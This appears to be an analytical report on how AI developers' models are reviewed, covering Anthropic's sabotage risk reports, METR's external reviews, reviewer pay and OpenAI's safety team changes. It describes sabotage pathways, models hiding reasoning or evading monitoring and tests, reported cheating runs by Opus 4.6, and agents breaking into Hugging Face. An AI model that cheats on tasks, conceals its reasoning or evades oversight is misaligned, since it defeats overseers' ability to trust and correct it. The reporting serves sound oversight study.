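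The people building a model know the most about it and have the strongest reasons to want it released. Their knowledge is useful evidence, but someone else should decide what to ask them and what their answers mean. Anthropic could have surveyed the same 16 people and had Alignment Stress Testing write the question, offer a wider range of answers and interview some of those who said no.

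## Anthropic's sabotage risk reports

A bank's validation file records the case for a model, the objections of people who did not build it, and how the bank responded. AI developers publish little like this. The closest counterpart is a series of Anthropic reports on sabotage risk, the risk that a model will do serious harm through its own actions, against its developer's intentions.

Anthropic published the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on 28 October 2025. The report mainly covered Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, and argued that the risk was very low. Two members of the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team criticised the argument in writing. METR read both documents and published its own review. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025), the analysis took six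 months and drew on information from hundreds of people.

Anthropic's safety framework did not yet require any of this. It required such an argument only once a model had crossed a capability threshold for AI research, and the company had judged that Opus 4 had not. Anthropic described the report as practice.

### Claims, pathways and residual risk

A model could commit sabotage by, for example, quietly doing poor safety research or leaving a hidden weakness in software that a later model could exploit. Anthropic (2025) excluded harm that people intend, such as using a model to make a weapon, and ordinary faults such as flattery.

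The argument runs in three steps:

1. The authors made three general claims about Opus 4. It was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those that required more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.
2. They described nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. For each one, they rated how much protection came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's monitoring and security, and any other obstacles.
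3. They judged the residual risk to be "very low but not negligible". They did not agree on a number, because they thought nobody understood the pathways well enough.

The evidence came from capability tests, a broad audit of the model's behaviour, and reports from staff who used it every day. For each claim, the authors also considered whether the model could have misled them, for example by pretending to be less capable than it was. They were least able to rule out that Opus 4 would leak confidential company information, though they thought a leak would contribute much less to a catastrophe than the other pathways.

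The report also has an expiry rule, much as a bank's approval lapses after a material change. Anthropic listed findings that would call the conclusion into doubt for a later model, such as a large improvement in reasoning. It decided that the report covered Opus 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The report was already partly out of date when Anthropic published it, because both of those models were already out.

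### What METR was allowed to see

METR's official review began on 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of the Stress-Testing team's review, samples of test data, and internal evidence for its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It also answered written questions.

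In the public version, Anthropic removed details of how it filters training data, how it trains its models, how successive models differ and how its internal research is progressing. It marked each cut where it occurred. METR compared the two versions and found the redactions small and justified on balance, since competitors could plausibly have used the missing information.

METR had less success checking whether Anthropic's answers were true. It could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but managed only one before publication. That interview turned up no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring.

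### A mistaken answer about training

METR's most productive question was about the model's reasoning traces. Anthropic's case relied partly on checking these traces for signs of bad intentions. But if training penalises a model for writing down harmful reasoning, the model may learn to leave that reasoning out without behaving any better.

METR therefore asked Anthropic to confirm that it had not trained Opus 4 in this way. Anthropic first answered that the pressure on the traces had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

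Anthropic blamed internal miscommunications that "became clear only in response to questions from METR". Its own reviewers had evidently not exposed them, although Bowman said that the Stress-Testing team had the same information as the authors, checked the report's facts and did its own analysis. METR may have had a better list of questions, since it had used a similar one when it tested GPT-5.

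Anthropic moved away from this kind of training pressure in Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and credited METR with helping to speed up some of the changes. This is the clearest case in the sabotage reports of criticism affecting a model as well as a document. The effect appears modest, because "speed up" suggests that Anthropic was already moving in that direction. METR is also an outside reviewer, so its influence is little evidence of how much influence Anthropic's internal reviewers have.

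Both sets of reviewers accepted that the risk was very low or low, but they doubted some of the arguments and evidence. According to Bowman, the Stress-Testing team also disagreed with some of the report's framing. METR's main remaining objection was that a model might be able to conceal a simple bad motive almost by instinct, without writing anything down, and the tests might not reveal it. METR thought this unlikely for Opus 4, given the model's limited abilities.

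An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. METR called an issue significant if it added real uncertainty to a claim without affecting the report's main conclusion. Anthropic largely agreed with both reviews but did not accept every concern. It thought more time might have settled some of the disagreements, but published without waiting.

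### The report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in early February 2026 and sent METR a draft sabotage report on 11 February. The company now relied less on the model being bad at long tasks. In Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, it made four claims:

1. Its standard training was relatively unlikely to give a model dangerous goals.
2. Its tests had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
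3. The model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. The model would find it very difficult to do ambitious harm despite the company's monitoring and security.

METR again agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible. However, its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) marked METR's view of the third claim as "uncertain". METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise many of the artificial test scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour.

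METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had not caught. While measuring the length of tasks the models could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and checks for the two models. If the assessment missed minor misbehaviour, it might also have missed something worse.

METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of the model's abilities and relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees.

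It may seem odd to doubt a central claim and accept the conclusion. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be reasonable:

1. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that training gave the model dangerous goals, a 10 per cent chance that the tests would miss them, and a 1 per cent chance that a model with undetected goals would cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is 1 in 100,000.
2. If the tests are much weaker than Anthropic thinks and would miss the goals half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 20,000. That is five times higher but still low.
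3. A model that can fool the tests may also be better at evading monitoring. If the chance of catastrophe therefore rises from 1 to 5 per cent, the overall risk becomes 1 in 4,000.

METR's doubt matters more in the third step, because one weakness undermines two of the protections. Such overlap will probably be harder to dismiss as models become more capable.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. In one answer it disclosed that a test of the model's ability to carry out secret side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's real score was probably lower than the published one. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

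METR shared a draft review on 25 February, and Anthropic sent back a revised report on 3 March. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. It moved from mostly agreeing with the first claim to agreeing with it, but remained uncertain about the third. Most of the objections Anthropic resolved were about gaps in its written reasoning, which it could fix with a better explanation. Many of the remaining objections required new experiments.

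METR (2026) published both versions of its review on 12 March. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but only had METR rephrase one minor point to protect confidential information. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future. Companies had no right of approval over METR's later industry-wide study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

### When Anthropic's policy calls for review

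Version 3 of Anthropic's safety framework made sabotage risk reporting part of a wider reporting system. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) covers sabotage as one of several threats. An earlier version of the framework already included a mandate for internal review, which the leader of the Stress-Testing team described in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*.

For a report under version 3, Anthropic gave the redacted passages to the Stress-Testing team and promised to share them with some external reviewers. It asks both groups to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

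Not every report automatically receives an outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can require one, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), it had not done so by August 2026. METR's reviews in early 2026 were still pilots, which leaves Anthropic considerable freedom over when to invite criticism.

On 8 May, METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the section's conclusion if it had only had the evidence in the report.

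### A higher risk rating in August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The company thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose the higher rating because it was less certain. The Next Web reported that senior people at Anthropic had argued on both sides.

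This time Anthropic also published a review by one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, which had access to internal messages, documents and code. The review, which took 24 minutes, found the section largely faithful to the record but one part too reassuring. It also noted that a method for keeping test material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and that Anthropic had completely redacted an informative incident it could have described in general terms.

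Anthropic called these criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report anyway. A bank would not treat the model as an independent validator, because the company under review built it. Even so, the model's review gave the public access to criticisms based on internal records that few outsiders have seen.

The August report also revealed a large gap in the February one. For eleven months, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons misuse had not run on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave feedback on its models. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in February. It found no clearly concerning misuse, but it raised its risk rating for that period from very low to low. Reviewers who assess only the argument they are given can miss a risk it omits. METR,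 for example, could hardly have caught this one, because its reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports covered sabotage and automated research.

### Changes to texts, training and releases

All the METR reviews appeared after the public had started using the models concerned.

| Anthropic's report | Main model covered | Model's release | METR's review published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 28 October 2025, about five months later |
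| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | 12 March 2026, about five weeks later |
| February 2026 risk report, section on automated research | Claude Opus 4.6 | Early February 2026 | 8 May 2026, about three months later |

The criticism clearly changed the reports, and METR's question about reasoning traces probably helped change how Anthropic trained later models. But neither Anthropic nor METR describes any criticism in these reviews that delayed, restricted or reversed a release. After the pilot reviews, Anthropic edited its report to clarify the existing situation and did not aim to introduce new safeguards.

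The reviewers may still have had influence. In its sabotage reviews, METR never graded an objection "critical", meaning serious enough to make it reject a report's main conclusion. Since the reviewers agreed that the risk was low, Anthropic had little reason to withdraw a model. The reports therefore do not show what the company would do if its Stress-Testing team concluded that a model was too dangerous to release.

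Late reviews can draw on evidence from public use, an advantage no review before launch can have. METR said it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 without several weeks of public use free of major incidents. Anthropic could follow the 2011 bank guidance on unfinished checks and limit a new model's access and uses until the reviewers finish. Because most of the sabotage pathways concern work inside Anthropic, those limits would need to begin with internal deployment.

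## Employee shares and the incentive to approve

The Anthropic employees who criticised the sabotage reports and OpenAI's reviewers all work for companies that pay staff partly in shares. A reviewer who holds shares in her employer may lose money if her findings delay a profitable model, or if she approves a model that causes a disaster. Share-based pay therefore gives her incentives both to approve a model and to object to it, but they are not equally strong.

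### How the two companies pay their staff

OpenAI and Anthropic give employees a stake in the company as well as a salary. Anthropic grants this stake as options and restricted stock units. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share once the employee has met certain conditions. Both vest over time, so employees earn them by staying and lose whatever has not vested if they leave. Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options when he joined in 2024. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a quarter of them vested after a year, and the rest were to vest monthly over the next three years.

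Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so Anthropic and OpenAI have organised sales for their staff. In April 2026 Anthropic ran one worth $4.66 billion, at about $25.91 a share. *OpenAI rachète pour 7 milliards de dollars d'actions auprès de ses employés* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that OpenAI bought back $7 billion of staff shares that August, at a valuation of $852 billion.

OpenAI's stock compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee across some 4,000 people, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis cited in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*. That was 34 times the average at 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public. Jacobs reported in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO* that OpenAI had also dropped its rule that new staff must work six months before any shares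 vest.

By December 2026 Anthropic was publicly traded and OpenAI was still private. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November at $83 a share and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from the $1.4 trillion or more it sought in September.

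Anthropic's prospectus, which it had to file before selling shares to the public, is the best source on staff holdings. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that outstanding options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise prices at the end of June, and that about half of this had vested. Dividing the total by the company's 5,300 employees gives about $18.5 million each. This average is a poor guide to a typical holding, because the total may include former employees' options and early employees probably own far more than recent recruits.

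Most of Anthropic's restricted stock units vest over four years of service, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* explains that vesting also depended on the registration of the share offering taking effect. So for much of 2026, everyone at Anthropic who held these units had a personal reason to hope that nothing would derail the listing. The company still raised its published estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" in August, ten weeks before it filed the prospectus. That counts slightly against the idea that owning shares keeps a company's reviewers from raising concerns, though the change was unlikely to worry many investors.

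Most staff cannot yet sell most of their shares. They could sell up to 10 per cent from the first day of trading, and eligible holders can sell another 35 per cent once Anthropic publishes its results for 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts the restriction on sales at 180 days for most holders, which runs to mid-May 2027. Until then, the people who review Anthropic's models will have much of their wealth tied to the company's share price.

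No frontier developer is publicly known to pay its safety reviewers differently from the people who build its models. The little direct evidence suggests that developers pay both groups the same way. When OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness, a senior AI risk post, it offered $555,000 a year plus shares.

### What a delay costs a reviewer

An illustrative calculation shows how shares could affect a reviewer's judgement. None of these figures comes from a real company.

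1. A reviewer holds $4 million in unvested shares. She suspects a fault in a new model and can recommend either a delay or a release.
2. A delay would lower the company's value by 1 per cent, which would cost her $40,000.
3. A release would add a 0.5 per cent chance of a disaster that halves the company's value. She would then lose $2 million, so the expected cost to her is 0.5 per cent of that, or $10,000.
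4. Her shares therefore give her a reason worth $30,000 to recommend release.

The result depends entirely on the assumptions.

| Assumption changed | Cost to her of delay | Expected cost to her of release | Her shares favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $40,000 | $10,000 | Release |
| Delay lowers the company's value by only 0.1% | $4,000 | $10,000 | Delay |
| Chance of disaster is 3% | $40,000 | $60,000 | Delay |
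| Disaster wipes out the company | $40,000 | $20,000 | Release |
| Disaster also does $2 trillion of harm to outsiders | $40,000 | $10,000 | Release |

Harm to outsiders does not change the reviewer's financial calculation unless it lowers the company's value through lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. At a company worth $1 trillion, the outside harm in the last row would make delay better for shareholders and outsiders combined, but the reviewer would still be $30,000 better off recommending release.

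The effect of this incentive is easy to overstate. A reviewer with $4 million in shares may not notice $30,000, particularly when her holding gains or loses more than that on an ordinary day. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, reported that Anthropic's shares had fallen below their listing price and then climbed to 45 per cent above it within about two weeks. People who choose to work on AI safety also tend to care about disasters for reasons other than money. The bias is more likely to show in doubtful cases, where a reviewer has to decide whether an odd result deserves another week of investigation.

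Her objection may not change the decision. If leadership would act on it only one time in ten, both sums fall by 90%, to $4,000 and $1,000, while any damage to her chances of promotion stays the same.

Options can further strengthen the incentive to approve, because an option's value cannot fall below zero. Someone whose exercise price is close to the current share price gains fully from a rise but is partly protected from a crash. This hardly matters for Anthropic's older options, which had an average exercise price of $2.89 and so behave almost exactly like shares.

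A stock market listing also lets a reviewer remove much of her conflict of interest by selling her vested shares once the selling restrictions end. But US law forbids her to trade on important nonpublic information. A serious fault in an unreleased model could well qualify, so she may be unable to sell when the conflict is greatest.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Share prices are only part of the problem, because an employer can also threaten to take shares away. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. They were not allowed to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, could lose shares that had already vested. (Strictly, these were units with a claim on OpenAI's profits.)

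Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, left in April without signing. He said the shares he expected to lose were about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

The day after the report, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and never would. He said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested shares. The documents also allowed OpenAI to exclude former staff from its share sales, which would have left them unable to sell their shares. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their shares and released most of them from their promise not to criticise the company.

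Altman may have signed the documents without reading that clause, since executives sign many papers. His statement that OpenAI had never used the power may also be true, but the threat could work without being carried out, as long as employees knew that leaving on bad terms might cost them several years' pay.

OpenAI's agreements affected what a reviewer could do if the company ignored her, though they did not punish staff for raising a problem internally. A reviewer whose objection fails can threaten to resign and explain why publicly, which gives executives a reason to take the objection seriously. The agreements made that threat far more expensive to carry out, so they weakened reviewers' influence as well as their incentives.

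On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI developers published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. Jacob Hilton, who later criticised the handling of Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India, signed openly. The signatories asked developers to stop making or enforcing agreements that bar criticism about risks, and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They considered ordinary whistleblower law insufficient because it mostly covers illegal acts, a problem discussed in a later section.

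The letter also asked companies not to retaliate by interfering with vested financial benefits. It did not ask the same for unvested shares, which employees normally forfeit when they leave for any reason. A recent recruit's entire stake in the company may be unvested.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gave up such a stake in September 2026, when he resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees there had to stay six months before any shares vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Mills (2026) in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. In his public resignation, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of gambling with people's lives in a race towards self-improving systems.

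Coxon's sacrifice makes his sincerity easier to believe, although the size of his grant is not public and he still held shares in OpenAI. But he is a poor example of a silenced reviewer. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so he was a builder rather than a reviewer. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, though he feared it would later, under pressure.

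His case shows that unvested shares do not stop everyone from leaving. It can't be used to estimate how many people with similar worries decided to wait another two months, since they had no reason to announce it.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, did not resign. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. A senior employee of a company about to list its shares could evidently say something very unflattering about it and keep his job. Still, a warning about the whole industry does not delay any particular product. A reviewer who objects to a model about to be released is asking colleagues to give up revenue, and there is no comparable public example from either company.

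### Bank rules on pay for control staff

US bank supervisors dealt with a similar conflict after the 2008 crisis. In June 2010 the federal banking agencies adopted their *Guidance on Sound Incentive Compensation Policies*, which covers bonuses, shares and other pay that depends on results. Most of it concerns people who take risks, such as traders and lenders. It also asks banks to pay the staff who control those risks enough to attract qualified people, and to base their incentive pay mainly on how well they do their own work, such as whether the bank follows its internal controls, rather than on the financial results of the units they review.

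The guidance does not forbid control staff from owning the bank's shares. This omission is fairly safe at a large bank because no single model has much effect on the share price. Even JPMorgan's loss of $6.2 billion in 2012 was only about 3 per cent of the bank's equity. By contrast, a frontier developer can earn a large part of its revenue from one flagship model, so a reviewer paid in company shares is close to being paid on the results of the unit she reviews.

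The Federal Reserve's *Incentive Compensation Practices* (2011) describes how 25 large banks were applying the guidance a year later. When the Federal Reserve began its review in late 2009, none had a well-developed way of adjusting pay for risk, and many made no effective adjustment. Before the crisis, the banks had rarely involved risk-control staff in decisions about pay, but by 2011 all 25 did. Senior executives by then had on average more than 60 per cent of their incentive pay deferred, and almost all the banks could reduce some employees' deferred pay after large losses.

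Most banks had not yet managed to tie those reductions closely to an individual's actions, especially below the top level. The Federal Reserve described changes in pay rules but did not measure whether they had made banks safer. Its findings show that supervisors can get large firms to rewrite their pay arrangements within two years, which is more than any outside body has asked of AI developers.

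Staff at Anthropic wait up to four years for their shares to vest, but this delay serves a different purpose from the deferral that the Federal Reserve wanted. A bank defers pay so that it can pay less if a risk turns out badly. Ordinary vesting rewards people for staying, so a reviewer who approved a faulty model would receive the same number of shares as one who caught the fault.

### Other ways to pay reviewers

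Paying reviewers in cash would be the most direct remedy. Without shares, the reviewer in the illustrative calculation would not lose $40,000 from a delay or $10,000 from a release. Her salary would still depend on the company's survival, but not on its share price next month. Anthropic already does something similar at a more senior level. A second Financial Express article on the *Anthropic IPO* reports that Neil Shah, who chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, receives a fixed annual fee, whereas the company's outside directors will receive $325,000 a year in shares on top of $100,000 in cash.

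OpenAI could manage the cost of giving reviewers cash instead of shares. If it had 200 reviewers and gave each of them $1.5 million a year, the total would be $300 million, or 0.6 per cent of the $50 billion in annualised revenue that the Hindustan Times reported for November 2026. The shares that people already own are a bigger difficulty. A builder who becomes a reviewer has years of old grants, and the company would have to buy them, or let her exchange them for cash at a price fixed before she starts.

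Deferring a reviewer's bonus works better in cash than in shares, because deferred shares would keep her exposed to the share price for longer. The company could hold back part of each year's bonus until it had seen how the models she reviewed behaved in use. Most faults that are ever discovered would probably show up within a year or two. Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days, while Anthropic took eleven months to correct the missing filters on its contractor platforms.

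Taking back pay for missed faults, known as clawback, is more attractive in theory than in practice. Suppose, again for illustration, that one model in 20 has a serious fault, and that a careful reviewer catches 90 per cent of these faults while a careless one catches half. Over ten reviews, the careful reviewer has about a 5 per cent chance of missing at least one fault, and the careless reviewer about a 22 per cent chance. Nearly four in five careless reviewers would therefore keep their pay, while a few careful ones would lose theirs through bad luck. Reviewers would also have a reason to keep quiet about faults they discovered after release, and to block models over trivial risks.

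A worse problem, as OpenAI's exit agreements show, is that clawback becomes a way to punish critics if the chief executive decides when to take the money back. A safer rule would let independent directors decide, and would apply only to people who hid a finding or falsely claimed to have run a test.

Tying pay to the quality of reviews is the option closest to the 2011 bank guidance. But paying for each fault found would produce long lists of trivial faults, and paying for punctual reviews would reward approval. A company could instead plant known faults in some models or test software and see which reviewers find them. It could also ask outsiders to repeat a sample of reviews, and compare each reviewer's predictions with what happened after release. These checks take skilled people's time, but they measure the work directly and do not depend on a rare disaster.

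### Keeping skilled reviewers

Developers have a good argument against all of this, because reviewers need nearly the same skills as builders, and rivals pay builders very large sums. NDTV Profit reported that Meta offered senior researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, in rare cases up to $1 billion, and hired more than 20 people from OpenAI. If reviewing paid less than building, the best reviewers would become builders or leave, and those who remained would be honest but unable to find the faults.

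The argument is about lower pay, and paying reviewers in cash does not have to mean paying them less. But cash worth the same as a share grant on the day of the award is still less attractive to anyone who expects the company to grow. Anthropic's shares were worth more than four times as much in early December 2026 as in the April staff sale, and a reviewer paid in cash would have missed that gain. A company could compensate by paying a premium. An extra 25 per cent would raise the hypothetical OpenAI bill from $300 million to $375 million. Some people would still prefer shares, but a developer might accept losing a few of them, since the share price is most likely to affect the judgement of the reviewers most excited by it.

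Paying reviewers in cash would not change the incentives of the people they advise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received a 2025 package worth $17.96 million, with less than 4 per cent in salary and about three-quarters in shares and options. He and the other co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares to philanthropy, though the pledges are not binding. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing he promised to take as long as safety required and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure".

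The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the main check on him that has no stake in the share price. But the founders and employees can overrule it if they act together, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the employees' votes on such matters come from a special class of stock that pays nothing. Zvi reports that employees receive this stock almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. That gives the most say to staff who have promised to give their gains away, although their charities will still receive more if the share price rises.

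## OpenAI's Preparedness team and reviewers' careers

A reviewer with no shares in her employer still has to think about her next job. OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risk, had three heads between 2023 and July 2026, and none stayed in the post for much more than a year.

### Three heads in three years

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team in 2023 and put Aleksander Madry, a professor on leave from MIT, in charge. In July 2024 the company moved him to research on AI reasoning. It did not announce the move, which became public through The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". This is one anonymous opinion, but if it is right, the team lost much of its influence when he left.

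Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, while Tejal Patwardhan, who had graduated from Harvard four years earlier, ran the team day to day. Around March 2025, Candela stepped down to become, as he put it, an intern on a team that applies AI to healthcare. He had spent years in management and wanted to write code again. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had been closely involved in preparing the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which came out a few weeks after he left.

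OpenAI did not replace him at first. The spokesperson said the company had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which advises on releases but does not decide them, and spread the preparedness work across several teams. Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at OpenAI for five years, chaired the SAG and in effect led this governance work.

OpenAI advertised for a new head of Preparedness in December 2025. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reported that Sam Altman had chosen Dylan Scandinaro. According to Mint's *'Things to move fast'* (2026), Scandinaro had spent about nine months at Anthropic, after working on artificially generated training data as a product manager at Google DeepMind. Altman called him "by far the best candidate I have met, anywhere". Within six months he had moved on to study recursive self-improvement,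 in which AI systems help to build better AI systems.

| Person | Role | Period | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | Head of Preparedness | 2023 to July 2024 | AI reasoning at OpenAI; left in May 2026 and returned in October |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Head of Preparedness | July 2024 to about March 2025 | Healthcare AI at OpenAI |
| Sandhini Agarwal | Chair of the SAG | From about February 2025 | Left OpenAI in July 2026 |
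| Dylan Scandinaro | Head of Preparedness | February to July 2026 | Recursive self-improvement at OpenAI |

The post was empty for about ten months between Candela and Scandinaro. Under the 2011 bank guidance, a validator's influence depends partly on stature, which usually takes time to build. Someone who has run a team for five months has had little chance to earn a reputation by winning an argument over a launch.

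All three heads took other jobs at OpenAI when they left the post. Nobody has reported that any of them reviewed a model leniently to get the next job or lost the post for being too strict.

### The disputed closure of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI reorganised its safety staff again. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain took over on an interim basis. The Next Web's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reported that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Agarwal left the same month.

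In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI called the change streamlining, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

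OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told The Next Web on 18 August. The spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement reported to Jain, whom the company now called its head of safety. OpenAI gave the same statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by then.

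Both sides describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, so they mostly disagree about what to call the new arrangement. In April 2025, OpenAI had already described the work as spread across several teams, so the team may have been loosely organised for much of its existence. The denial adds the important detail that one person oversees all the specialists. But the safety teams, including Jain's, report to an executive who is also responsible for research.

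OpenAI had already closed other safety teams, including the Superalignment team in May 2024 and the AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI closed a third team, with seven employees, in early 2026. None of these teams worked mainly on release review, so the closures are better evidence of how long safety teams last at OpenAI than of how well it reviews models.

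Madry came back in October. In a post reproduced in La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026), he wrote that AI progress had entered "a different regime" since he left. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked him to return to work on the pace of progress and how it should affect the company's strategy. Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026) noted that neither man gave him a formal title. A reviewer with a worrying test result needs to know who must respond to it, and Madry's return did not make that clearer, though an adviser the chief scientist listens to may well have more influence than the head of a team.

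### Cognitive capture

Reviewers who work closely with builders may come to share their assumptions without being bribed or ordered to, which is called cognitive capture. James Kwak, the law professor who commented on JPMorgan's spreadsheet error, described something similar among financial regulators in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014). He argued that regulators more readily adopt the views of people they identify with, look up to or know socially. All three conditions are probably present at AI developers, where reviewers often have the same training as the builders, know that rivals will pay very high salaries for the best of them, and eat in the same canteen.

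A career incentive works differently from capture. Suppose a reviewer finds an odd result and suspects a fault, but doesn't press the point because she hopes to join the product team next year. She is at least half aware of what she is doing. A captured reviewer sincerely sees nothing to worry about in the same result, because everyone she respects has told her that such results are normal. JPMorgan's reviewers, who trusted a more sophisticated model, were probably captured in this sense.

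Paying a reviewer in cash, or barring her from joining the product team, would do little about capture, because a captured reviewer has no hidden doubts that better incentives would lead her to voice. The company would instead have to expose her to people who think differently, for example by having a newcomer repeat part of her review without seeing her conclusions.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned around the start of October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* (2026) summarises his complaint that the company fixes problems as they emerge. He wanted AI developers to learn from aviation and nuclear engineering, where people plan for failures in advance. OpenAI replied that it was continuing to strengthen its safety practices.

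A reviewer who accepts the approach Robinson criticised may treat an unexplained test result as something to monitor after launch. Sharing the builders' view does not prove that she is captured, since the view may be correct. Public use does reveal faults that tests miss, as OpenAI learned from the flattering version of GPT-4o. But it would be worrying if she had never asked which faults a company can safely discover this way. A company can reverse flattery within days, but it cannot reverse the help a model has given someone in making a biological weapon.

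### Three dismissals

Career incentives include the fear of losing a job as well as the hope of getting a better one. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They had helped investigate how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the company cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

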